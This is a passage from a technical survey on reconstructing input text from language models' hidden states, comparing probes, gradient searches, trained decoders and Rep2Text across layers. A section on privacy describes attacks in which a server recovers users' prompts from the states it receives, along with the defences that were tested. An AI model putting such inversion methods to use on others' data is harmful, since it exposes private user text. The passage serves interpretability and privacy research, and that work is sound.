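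In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) used the model's state at the marker that opens every input as their blank vector. This state cannot contain anything about the tokens after it. For each token the decoder wrote, they subtracted the token's probability with the blank vector from its probability with the real state.

They warn that the difference shows where a state helped the decoder, which may not be the token that the state describes. In one test, the input was "304+309=613" and the state contained only the fact that the answer began with 6. Yet the state seemed to help most with the digits of the second number. The decoder writes from left to right, so once it had written the first number, knowing the start of the answer helped it choose the second. By the time it reached the 6, the two numbers already determined the answer.

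Testing on random tokens is a more direct way to rule out guessing, and SIPIT passed this test. But a low score on random tokens doesn't prove that the scores on real text came from guessing. A decoder trained on ordinary prose will tend to turn a random string into prose, and the language model may process gibberish in an unusual way.

Comparing the trained model with an untrained one tests whether training made any difference. The injectivity theorem covers randomly initialised models, so even a perfect reconstruction may not be evidence of anything the model learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran this comparison with probes on ELMo, an older language model with two layers that take context into account. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from a version whose context layers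 had random weights, so training those layers raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

Hewitt and Liang then designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "nurse", for example, might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its arbitrary label. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity:

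| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large network memorises far better, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the states themselves represent parts of speech. Selectivity is also higher for ELMo's second layer (31.4) than for the untrained version (20.6).

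Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than the second (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps a probe that predicts the part of speech from the word. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore not mean that it represents grammar better.

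Control tasks remain a standard baseline for probes, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as one. But Hewitt and Liang overstate their case when they write that only the probe can learn a control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve one by returning the label each word had in the training data. The model's states matter too, because the probe must recognise the word from them. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. A difference in selectivity between two layers may therefore reflect how easily a probe can recognise words in each.

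Selectivity has a serious limitation as a measure of reconstruction. It counts easy word recognition against a layer, because a probe meant to detect grammar can use word recognition as a shortcut. A reconstruction decoder is supposed to recognise words, so a reconstruction score should count easy recognition in the layer's favour.

### InversionView

Another approach is to stop asking for one best guess. Huang and colleagues look for all the inputs that would have produced nearly the same state. If these inputs have the same subject but different verbs, they conclude that the state encodes the subject and not the verb. For an observed state z, they define the set as

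B(z, ε) = all inputs x with D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the state the model computes for x, D is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold researchers choose. The set is usually too large to list, so they train a decoder to generate candidates and add randomness to vary them. They run every candidate through the original model, measure how far its state is from z, and look for what the candidates within ε of z have in common.

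The decoder cannot inflate the result just by writing plausible text, because a candidate with the wrong state falls outside the threshold. But it could still miss part of the set. If it generated only sentences about nurses, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the state encodes "nurse". Huang and colleagues checked for such gaps using a small model trained to add three-digit numbers, which has only 810,000 possible inputs. For each of eight states, they computed the probability the decoder gave to every input. No input whose state was near the observed one had an unduly low probability.

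They also trained a two-layer model to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. In one example, the letter was "g" and the count was 3. After the first layer's attention step, the inputs within the threshold all had "g" as the letter to count, but some had a count of 4. After the feed-forward step, only inputs with a count of 3 remained. At the colon in the second layer, the count was still 3 but the letter could also be "c" or "m", so most of the information about the letter was gone. An ordinary reconstruction from the colon would have contained some arbitrary letter, and its score would not have shown that the model had kept the count, which was all it needed to answer correctly.

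The threshold reconciles this with injectivity, which implies that the state at the colon still identifies the exact input. With ε = 0, the set would normally contain only inputs that are identical up to that position. Huang and colleagues use a larger ε to ignore differences that barely change the state, reasoning that later parts of the model can use large changes more easily than tiny ones.

The result therefore depends on ε. For the sum 550+737, they examined the output of one attention head at the equals sign. The distances are fractions of the length of the observed vector:

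| Threshold | Examples that come within it | What all the sums inside have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 539+709, 560+794 | The first number starts with 5 and the second with 7 |
| 0.05 | 754+530, 760+522 | One number starts with 5 and the other with 7 |
| 0.14 | 570+691, 805+507 | At least one number starts with 5 |

Huang and colleagues argue that different thresholds give more or less detailed versions of the same answer. This has to be true for a fixed measure of distance. Raising the threshold only adds inputs, so anything true of every input in the larger set is also true of every input in the smaller one. But whether a researcher reports that the head keeps the order of the numbers still depends on the threshold.

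Looking only at the nearest inputs can be misleading. For the sum 982+347, the inputs with the closest states at the plus sign all began with 98, which suggests that the state stores the first two digits. But no two states at that position were more than 0.0184 apart, whatever the first number was, so the set of inputs within the usual threshold of 0.1 contains every possible sum, and these inputs have nothing in common. Replacing the state with its average over many inputs hardly changed the model's predictions. A precise enough decoder might well recover 982 from this state, but the model doesn't seem to use that information.

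That replacement test matters because a small distance alone doesn't show that the model ignores a difference. If all the states at a position share one large component, dividing by their length makes every difference look small. A later layer could still remove the shared component and amplify the rest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their distances treat all directions equally, which may not be the best choice.

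Changing the distance measure can also change which inputs count as close, and neither set of close inputs has to contain the other. If distances were not divided by vector length, the same ε would be stricter in deeper layers, where von Strauss found longer vectors, and those layers would seem to encode more detail. For GPT-2 Small, Huang and colleagues used cosine distance, which ignores length, and got similar results with Euclidean distance. For the larger GPT-2 XL, they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.25 because the decoder often produced too few varied inputs that were close enough. They could not tell whether few such inputs existed or the decoder had failed to find them, so even here the decoder's quality affected how much detail they could read from a state.

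## How well can text be recovered from one layer, and does depth make it harder?

In many experiments, text is harder to reconstruct from deeper layers, even when the decoder receives the states at all positions. When Dong and colleagues tested Llama-2, token F1 fell from 88.2 out of 100 at layer 2 to 56.0 at layer 32. The model may gradually discard its input. Alternatively, deep states may keep the information but be harder to decode, which is possible because two texts almost never share a state.

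### Searching for an input that fits

Gradients can guide a search by showing which small change to the input would reduce the mismatch with the stored states. But there is no such thing as a small change to the word "nurse", so most searches replace the embeddings of the unknown tokens with free vectors, which can take any values, as SIPIT does at each position. They run these vectors through the model and adjust them to reduce

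L(w) = ‖ψ(w) − h‖²

Here w stands for the free vectors, ψ(w) for the states they produce at the chosen layer, and h for the stored states. At the end, the search replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is most similar to it. Dong and colleagues call their simplest version Embedding Recovery. It starts all the vectors at zero and updates them for 50,000 steps by default.

A search like this can get stuck. Suppose that embeddings and states are single numbers, that the vocabulary has only two tokens, and that the stored state is 0.9:

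| Position of the free vector | Token at that position | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nurse | 0.9 |
| 2 | none | 0.1 |
| 3 | king | 0.4 |
| 3.5 | none | 0.8 |
| 4 | none | 0.3 |

A search that starts at "king" has to raise the state from 0.4 to 0.9. Moving left lowers the state at first, so the search moves right and stops at 3.5, a local minimum where a small step in either direction makes the match worse. The nearest token is "king", so the search returns "king", although only "nurse" produces 0.9. Running the model on "king" would reveal the mistake, because the state would be 0.4 instead of 0.9.

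Depth makes this worse because the gradient has to pass back through every layer. By the chain rule, it is

2 (ψ(w) − h)ᵀ × J(l) × … × J(2) × J(1)

where J(k) describes how the output of layer k responds to small changes in its input. If every layer doubled the gradient, it would grow 256-fold over 8 layers and more than four-billion-fold over 32. Steps based on such a gradient can jump far past the solution. With Embedding Recovery, Dong and colleagues measured gradients of around 10¹² at layer 8. Each layer can also bend the relation between vectors and states a little more and so create more local minima.

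They designed a second method, Token Basis Selection, to keep the gradient under control. It builds each free vector from a set of fixed perpendicular directions, which it derives from the model's embedding table, and adjusts the weights of these directions:

w = α arctan(z × B)

Here z holds the weights, B holds the directions and α is 5/π. The arctangent keeps every number in w between −2.5 and 2.5. It also flattens out for large inputs, so the gradient shrinks as the weights grow. Token Selection, the older search that recovered no correct tokens, gives a weight to every token in the vocabulary and mixes their embeddings by those weights. For Llama-3, this takes about 30 times as many weights per position. On Llama-2, it failed even at layer 2, and its mismatch stayed near 0.01 whatever the step size.

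### Scores at different depths of Llama-2

Dong and colleagues ran their searches on 479 short instructions of up to 63 tokens, using the 32-layer Llama-2:

| Layer | Method | Token F1 | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 88.2 | 52.6 |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 87.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 82.6 | 48.2 |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 69.1 | 31.7 |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 75.3 | 27.4 |
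| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 56.0 | 4.0 |

Between layers 2 and 8, Embedding Recovery's F1 barely changed, but it lost most of its exact matches. The deeper search introduced stray tokens, such as "två017" instead of "2/2/2017". At layer 16, its F1 was only 7.6 on a random subset of 200 texts. Token Basis Selection scored 69.1 at the same layer, so much of the text was still recoverable.

Token Basis Selection scored lower on F1 and semantic similarity at layer 16 than at layer 24. The layer-16 reconstructions contained many Russian and Korean tokens in place of English words. The search stopped improving after 20,000 steps at layer 16, but continued to improve until step 30,000 at layer 24. A smaller step size didn't help. Dong and colleagues suspect the optimisation is the cause, but leave the question to future work.

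The dip at layer 16 can't come from missing information, because the model computes its layer-24 states from its layer-16 states. Anyone with the weights and the layer-16 states can run the model forward to layer 24 and search from there, which would raise F1 from 69.1 to 75.3.

The same reasoning applies to the last layer. Dong and colleagues compared their searches with logit2text, an earlier trained decoder that receives only the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. Logit2text had an F1 of 75.2 on the same texts. The model computes those probabilities from its last layer, so someone with the layer-32 states could compute them and use logit2text to improve on 56.0. Some of logit2text's score may come from guessing, since it was trained on similar texts.

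Dong and colleagues also used steps ten times larger for the deeper layers to save time, although they found elsewhere that smaller steps work better at those layers. In a test on long programming prompts, reducing the step size to a fifth at the same layer of Llama-3 raised F1 from 49.6 to 76.2, a gain as large as the difference between layers 8 and 32 in the table.

With better settings, Dong and colleagues recovered even long texts accurately from the middle layer of Llama-3. The average F1 was 97.9 for the 25 longest prompts from one medical collection and 96.7 for the 25 longest from another. They also recovered the 4,112-token prompt, a medical enquiry, from layer 16, with an F1 of 86.88 and a semantic similarity of 95.19. Unlike Llama-3, Qwen2.5-Coder also gave exact matches on long prompts, for 64% of them in one set of programming tasks. Dong and colleagues suspect that extra bias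 terms in Qwen's attention make its states easier to invert, but they did not test this.

Many of the remaining errors were near misses. In one prompt, the search returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend" because the embedding of "boyfriend" was closest to the vector it had found, while that of "friend" was third closest. Dong and colleagues suggest keeping several candidates instead of committing to the closest one. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) describes an attack that does this. A trained decoder proposes a short list of tokens for each position, and a search keeps the two partial texts whose recomputed states best match the observed ones.

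### Decoders that learn to translate

Dong and colleagues built their trained decoder from T5, a model of a type common in machine translation, and a small network that converts the language model's states into vectors T5 accepts. On short instructions, the decoder recovered text from the middle layer of Llama-3.1 with an F1 of 96.9 and got 61% of the texts exactly right. This is better than any of the searches on Llama-2.

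T5 does worse on unfamiliar text. On general prompts that were longer and less like its training data, its F1 fell to 65.8. Given a prompt containing a database table, a version of T5 trained on general prompts filled much of its output with markers for unknown tokens. T5's errors are also harder to notice than those of a search, because it writes fluent text but may leave out whole sentences from the middle or end. Search errors tend to be foreign words and stray symbols in otherwise correct sentences.

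An earlier study shows how much a depth curve can depend on the decoder. Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models*, read Llama-2's states in two ways without training anything. They either looked up the token whose input embedding was most similar to the state or applied the model's own output step. The scores are token F1, and the layer numbers are theirs:

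| Layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar embedding | 85.1 | 73.4 | 65.4 | 61.7 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 26.1 | 16.7 |
| Output step | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 13.1 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 23.0 |

Both rows use the same states, but one curve falls with depth and the other rises. Some of the rise may be an artefact of the score, because the output step predicts the next token. At "The" it might return "nurse", which token F1 would count as correct.

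Wan and colleagues then trained a decoder called Embed Parrot to convert layer-30 states back into the original embeddings, and looked up the most similar token for each result. This raised F1 from 26.1 to 66.0 in one table, or to 62.5 in another that labels the same figures differently. Layer 30 therefore still held much of the information that the simple lookup missed. They trained Embed Parrot on only one deep layer of each model, so the results don't show how its performance changes with depth.

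A trained decoder can do better on deep layers than on shallow ones. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, from layer 3 to layer 31, and found the early ones substantially harder to decode. However, it scored how well the decoder recovered a text's gist and details, not its exact tokens. Deep states may suit a decoder that expresses meaning, while shallow states suit one that identifies words because they are closer to the embeddings.

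### What failed searches look like

Słowikowski and Majewski examined failures on the last layer of GPT-2, using the first ten tokens of web pages. Their method works from left to right, as SIPIT does, but adjusts a free vector for up to K steps before trying any real token. It then runs the model on the C nearest tokens in turn and accepts the first that reproduces the stored state. If none does, it uses the nearest token.

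| Maximum steps (K) | Candidates (C) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5 |

They attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the larger number of candidates, but they also doubled the number of steps. In a separate test that kept the number of candidates at 2,000, 2,000 steps were enough to reach about 84%, so the extra steps may account for about half of the rise. Ten thousand candidates are also a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the gradient no longer has to point very precisely at the right token.

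Because the method doesn't tie the vector to a token until the end, Słowikowski and Majewski could track how close it came to the right one. In successful runs, the right token was typically the nearest to the vector well before step 300, but in failed runs it typically never became the nearest, even after 2,000 steps, though it was rarely far down the ranking. They conclude that the failed searches had settled in a flat region near the correct token.

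Of the 542 errors in one run of 450 prompts, 417 involved tokens that start a new word. Errors were most frequent on common words such as "the", "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such words lie close together, so a slight error in the vector leads to a neighbouring word. The embeddings of names and numbers are further apart. The counts exaggerate the contrast because common words appear more often, but the explanation fits the near misses that Dong and colleagues saw.

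In these failures, the mismatch jumped at the first wrong token, so the two texts did not share the same states. SIPIT's published code recovered all of the first 100 prompts exactly, while the most thorough version of this method recovered 96. SIPIT's code was also faster, taking 0.65 seconds per token instead of 30.6, because it stops as soon as a token fits.

### Recovering text from altered states

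Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, deliberately damaged the states before searching. They took 64 web texts of up to 256 tokens, recorded the states at several layers of BERT, GPT-2 and OPT models, and added random noise. They measured the damage as a correlation distance c, which is 0 for an unchanged state and close to 1 for one that is almost unrelated to the original. The amount of noise needed for a given distance is

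noise variance = state variance × (1/(1 − c)² − 1)

At a distance of 0.4, the noise variance is already 1.8 times the variance of the state itself, and at 0.8 it is 24 times as large. The table shows the percentage of wrong tokens for one text about a snowboarding competition, read from four of BERT's 12 layers:

| BERT layer | No noise | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
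| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 100 |
| 9 | 15 | 6 | 28 | 100 |

Across all 64 texts, recovery from the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m was nearly perfect up to a distance of about 0.7.

Text can be recovered despite this much noise because BERT's states have 768 dimensions and the noise points in a random direction. As a rough model, suppose that different tokens produce unrelated states. At a distance of 0.7, a wrong token would be the closer match only if the noise pushed the state about six standard deviations towards it, which is very unlikely to happen for any of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary. At 0.8, four standard deviations are enough, and on average about one wrong token would be closer than the right one. This estimate fits the sudden breakdown at layer 0.

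In the last row, the search at layer 9 got 15% of the tokens wrong without noise but only 6% with a little noise. Random noise can't add information about the text, so most of the errors without noise must have come from the search settling on a poor solution. This is only one text, but it shows that a search can fail even when the text is recoverable from the states.

GPT-2 and some of the larger OPT models tolerated noise less well. Onoo and colleagues found no clear link between noise tolerance and the length of the state vectors or the size of the vocabulary. Their search mixes token embeddings in much the same way as Token Selection, which works well on BERT but recovered nothing from layer 2 of Llama-2.

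### Do transformers discard most of their input?

Badger (2024) argues in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* that attention loses information about the input. Attention gives some tokens a large weight at the expense of others, and Badger reasons that a token with hardly any weight could change without affecting the output. A transformer's many attention heads and layers could make up for this, but Badger expected the whole model to lose information too.

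To test this, Badger searched for inputs that matched the last layer of small, eight-layer transformers. The search started from random vectors and ran for 500 steps. Badger added a little noise to the true embeddings, measured how far the states moved, and counted a match as close enough only if it was closer than that. Badger then converted the vectors back into tokens using the pseudo-inverse of the embedding table, which approximately undoes a matrix multiplication. The score was the share of positions with a wrong token, a version of the Hamming distance that ignores padding.

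Badger ran the same search on masked mixers, which replace attention with learned weights between positions that are the same for every text. A mask prevents positions from receiving information from later ones. The search recovered the input almost perfectly from untrained mixers, and recovery from larger mixers stayed that accurate after training on simple children's stories. The search recovered little or nothing from the transformers. Training improved recovery from the transformers somewhat, and the gap between the two kinds of model narrowed substantially with ten times as much training.

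Badger also reports that mixers do better than transformers at two practical tasks. When searching 8,192 passages for the one that matched a query, a mixer found it 70.6% of the time, compared with 50.4% for a transformer. Mixers also learned much more efficiently to compress a text into the last-token state and write the text out again. These results show that mixers learn to produce more useful summaries under the same training conditions, but not that a transformer's full set of states lacks the text.

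The reconstruction results don't show this either. The transformers already failed before training, when their weights were random, and the injectivity proof covers this case. Attention weights can be tiny but are never exactly zero, and the residual stream carries each token's embedding forward regardless of its attention weight. A mixer's fixed weights may also make its states change more smoothly with the input, which would make the search for the input easier even if the states contain no more information.

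*Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, a set of online notes by Badger, describes similar searches that failed after a single layer of trained GPT-2. The search recovered "The sky is blue." exactly when it could choose only among that sentence's words, but it returned "day or day blue or" when Badger allowed the words of a slightly longer sentence. Using other distance measures or working on one position at a time didn't help. An attempt to use three layers together also failed, although the code shown runs the first layer three times instead of running the first three layers.

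Yet SIPIT recovers text exactly from the same model, and Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 97.5% of their prompts from its last layer. The main difference is that both methods test real tokens and fix each one before moving on. Badger's searches looked for any vectors that produced nearly the right states and converted them to tokens only at the end, so they could match the states and still return the wrong text. In the two-token example, the position 3.5 could produce a state of exactly 0.9 even though "nurse" is the only token that does. Badger found that many artificial inputs can produce nearly the same states as a text, but showing that information is lost would require another real text that does so.

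To show that a layer has lost information about the text, an experimenter would need to find two texts with the same states, or check every token and find that several fit equally well. A failed search shows neither, and none of the falling curves comes with such evidence. The search that Nikolaou and colleagues ran on GPT-2 hardly slowed with depth. The evidence for larger models is less complete, since Dong and colleagues recovered only 4% of texts in full from the last layer of Llama-2. But the scores at layers 16 and 32 are both lower than what has been shown to be possible from the same states. The curves mostly show how hard the states are to decode with a particular method, and so how much usable information they hold for that method.

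### Consequences for privacy

Sending only deep states to a server does not keep a text private. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes an attack in which a server follows the agreed procedure but uses the states it receives to search for the user's input. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) recovered over 90% of the text in most settings with simple attacks that exploit how hidden states form clusters. These attacks treat words largely independently, so a mistake on one word hardly affects the rest.

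Dong and colleagues tested several defences against their trained decoder on the middle layer of Llama-3. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits lowered F1 only from 88.8 to 88.6. At one level of noise on the input embeddings, the model's accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell from 65% to below 40%, while reconstruction was almost unaffected. Even the weakest noise they tried on the hidden states stopped Token Basis Selection, but the trained decoder still worked at noise levels that only mildly reduced the model's accuracy. They recommend running the whole model inside protected hardware instead of disguising the states.

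## How much text can be recovered from the state at one position?

A decoder that receives only the last-token state can get information from later layers that earlier ones lack. At layer 0, the state at "noon" contains nothing about the nurse. From layer 1 on, attention brings in the earlier words. In layer 2, attention reads from positions that have already gathered information from other words, so "noon" can pick up from "called" both the verb and the nurse who called. In principle, the layer 1 state is already enough to identify the whole text, because two texts almost never share a last-token state, but the words may be much easier to decode a few layers later.

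### Is there enough room in one state?

Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so an arbitrary token takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits to specify, and an arbitrary text of 16 tokens takes about 272 bits. A Llama-3.1-8B state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, which is 241 times as many. Even if only the sign of each number were reliable, the remaining 4,096 bits could specify 241 arbitrary tokens.

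The model doesn't have to use this capacity to record the text, though. Training shapes a state to help predict the next token and to supply later positions with information, and neither requires a readable copy of every word.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, estimated how much information the states of Llama 3.2-1B carry in practice. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to encode each state as a string of 0s and 1s. They then calculated the entropy of the states in bits from how often each digit was 1. This estimate came close to the known value when they tested the method on artificial data.

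They then took 262,144 texts and read the states at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. At any position, deeper layers had higher entropy. Within one layer, entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which happened later in deeper layers. The model computes each state from the text alone, so this entropy is information about the text. However, the estimate includes only differences large enough for the autoencoder to reproduce, and exact states contain many smaller ones.

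A longer text doesn't always put more information at the last position. Cho and colleagues gave the model texts labelled by sentiment, followed by one for it to label, and found that the entropy at the final colon fell as they added labelled examples. They suggest that the examples lead the model to suppress information the task doesn't need.

### Rep2Text

In Rep2Text, Zhao and colleagues connect a last-token state to a writing model through an adapter, a two-layer network that turns the state h into 16 vectors, one for each token of a 16-token text:

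x(i) = LN(W × h + g(i) × m(i)), for i = 1 to 16

Here m(i) is the i-th part of the network's output, g(i) is a learned number that controls how much of it to use, and LN is layer normalisation. W converts h to the right length if the two models have states of different sizes. Each x(i) is therefore a copy of the same state plus a part that the network adds. With Llama-3.1-8B as both models, the adapter has about 140 million weights.

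The writing model receives these vectors in place of word embeddings, followed by an instruction, and produces the text one token at a time. Zhao and colleagues kept this model fixed and trained only the adapter, showing the writing model the correct earlier words at each step. Fine-tuning the writing model as well, with 960,000 more passages, raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.03. Changing the number of vectors had a larger effect, with scores improving up to 16 vectors but falling with 32.

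Rep2Text recovered roughly half of the words in 1,000 new Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens, with ROUGE-1 ranging from 0.45 to 0.64 across different pairs of models. It often reproduced a passage's pattern with the wrong details. For example, it turned a page listing people called Rob James into one listing people called Mark Jones. That reconstruction had a ROUGE-1 of only 0.4, although the phrase "may refer to" and the word "singer" were both in place.

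In a slightly longer example, Rep2Text recovered the opening of a biography of the actor Phil LaMarr with a token F1 of 0.94. LaMarr is well known, though, so the decoder may have supplied some of the facts itself.

The control with mismatched pairs showed that guessing alone can't explain the average results. Zhao and colleagues also trained a decoder to write each text with its words in reverse order, a task where a language model's ability to predict ordinary sentences helps much less. Token F1 was still 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the normal order.

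The mismatched pairs also allow a rough estimate of the usable information in the state. The training loss was 3.078 per token with mismatched states and 1.329 with the right ones. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, the difference of 1.749 equals about 2.5 bits per token, or 40 bits for the whole passage. The estimate is rough because it comes from training data and the loss includes a small penalty for overconfidence. Even so, 40 bits is a tiny fraction of the 65,536 in the state.

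Rep2Text also works to some extent on texts unlike its training data. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 32-token Wikipedia passages and tested it on one-sentence clinical summaries, using states from Mistral-7B. ROUGE-1 fell only from 0.41 to 0.37, but token F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The reconstructions usually described a patient but got specific facts wrong. Vec2Text, an older method for inverting sentence embeddings, did almost as well on Wikipedia, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.38, but scored only 0.14 on the clinical summaries. For one summary of a patient's symptoms, it produced the life story of a man from New York City. Part of the difference could come from the much smaller language model that Vec2Text uses, although Rep2Text gained little from larger models.

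### Longer texts

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each text length. Each model in the table both produces the states and reconstructs the text from them. GPT-4.1-mini judged how well the reconstructions preserved the topic.

| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
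| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

As texts get longer, the number of correct words grows but their share falls, from about 5 of 8 words to about 23 of 64. Many of the matches in longer texts are probably common words like "the" and "of", which count as correct wherever the decoder puts them. That would explain why ROUGE-1 is 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens even though hardly any pairs of neighbouring words are correct.

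Zhao and colleagues describe the last-token state as an information bottleneck. The state is large enough for texts of these lengths, since 64 arbitrary tokens take only 1,086 bits, less than 2% of what it can store. But the model may leave out details of longer texts or store them in a form that is hard to read. The adapter may also need more training examples to learn to reconstruct longer texts, and it had the same number, 640,000, at every length.

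They conclude that the state keeps the general topic of a long text and loses most of the wording. As evidence, they compare the BERTScore of 0.63 at 256 tokens with the 0.40 from mismatched pairs. But those pairs had only 16 tokens, and unrelated long passages may score higher than unrelated short ones. The topic score is better evidence because it doesn't depend on overlapping words.

### Which layer is best?

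To compare layers, Zhao and colleagues trained a new adapter for each one. The table shows their results for 16-token texts and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. GPT-4.1-mini also judged the last three columns.

| Layer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Sentence structure | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
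| 20 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The score for sentence structure peaks at layer 10 and the score for entities, such as names, at layer 15, while the topic score stays at its maximum from layer 10 to layer 20. The exact peaks are uncertain, because a difference of 0.01 could come from chance in training. For Gemma-7B, ROUGE-1 was 0.53 at layer 9, 0.51 at layer 10 and 0.53 at layer 13, and the layer-10 result came from a separate set of runs. It is clearer that the scores decline at different rates, since between layers 10 and 30 of Llama the structure score drops by 0.13 and the topic score by only 0.03.

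Other models have their best layers elsewhere. In Mistral-7B, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.52 at layer 5 to 0.55 at layer 15, then fell to 0.47 at layer 30. In Llama-3.2-3B, it stayed at about 0.46 up to layer 13 and then declined. Gemma-7B did best at layer 26 of 28, where ROUGE-1 reached 0.64, the highest of any model. But its entity score there was also 0.64, compared with 0.75 for Mistral at layer 15, so the decoder recovered more of the words from Gemma's states but fewer of the correct names.

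The decline after layer 15 in the table isn't a general property of Llama's states. *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, which found early layers harder to decode than deep ones, also used last-token states. Its best layer was 31, the deepest it tested, though some kinds of text did best at intermediate layers. It used states from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained the writing model along with the adapter, and tested texts of up to 64 tokens from six sources, including news, scientific papers and chatbot requests. Its scores came from a separate model that answered questions about each text using only the reconstruction. Any of these differences could have moved the peak.

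The same study shows how much the training goal affects what a decoder recovers. After ordinary training, the decoder produced eight reconstructions of each text, and the researchers trained it to prefer the better ones. In a test on layer 27 of Qwen3-4B, rewarding only the gist raised the gist score from 0.25 to 0.36 but lowered the F1 for names and numbers from 0.23 to 0.20. On clinical summaries, a decoder for Llama at first conveyed the patient's sex correctly 96% of the time, but after four rounds of preference training this fell to 70%, which is what the question-answering model scored without any text. The states were the same, so they must still have contained the patient's sex.

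A decoder can also be designed to match the state instead of the text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes texts whose states resemble a given one. The researchers tested it on 21 languages and domains absent from its training data. In 12, the states of its texts were closer to the target states than the best match found by searching 10 million tokens of the same kind of text. These texts show what kind of input produces a similar state, but they may not include the original.

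### What a position keeps of its own token

The state at "noon" starts out as the embedding of "noon", but this token may become harder to recover as layers add information about the rest of the sentence and the next word. To study this, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same six-layer transformer for three tasks: predicting the next token, filling in masked tokens and translating. They collected states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters and measured the mutual information between a state's cluster and the token at its position. A cluster identifies the token completely if all its states come from the same token, but some of that information is missing if tokens such as "is" and "was" share clusters.

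In the next-token model, information about the input token fell steadily with depth, while information about the upcoming token rose. Information about the input token fell more slowly in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, because that model has to predict the token at the same position and the token's identity must be available again at the end. Voita and colleagues found similar curves when they checked how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same token rather than to one of its ten closest competitors.

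Later layers can't restore information that a whole layer of states has lost, but they can restore information lost from a single position. Voita and colleagues conclude that the masked-word model gets it from other tokens in the sentence. The middle layers may also have kept it in differences too small to affect the clusters, which the top layers then enlarged. The injectivity result suggests the same for the next-token model, because the exact state at each position still identifies every token up to that position.

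Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, repeated this kind of test on 25 models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained probes to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense. In English, linear probes identified the base form with 80 to 100% accuracy in early layers and did worse in later ones, though the decline was smaller in large next-token models. Accuracy for inflection stayed above 90% almost throughout. In the two models they tested at different stages of training, base forms became harder to read as training went on.

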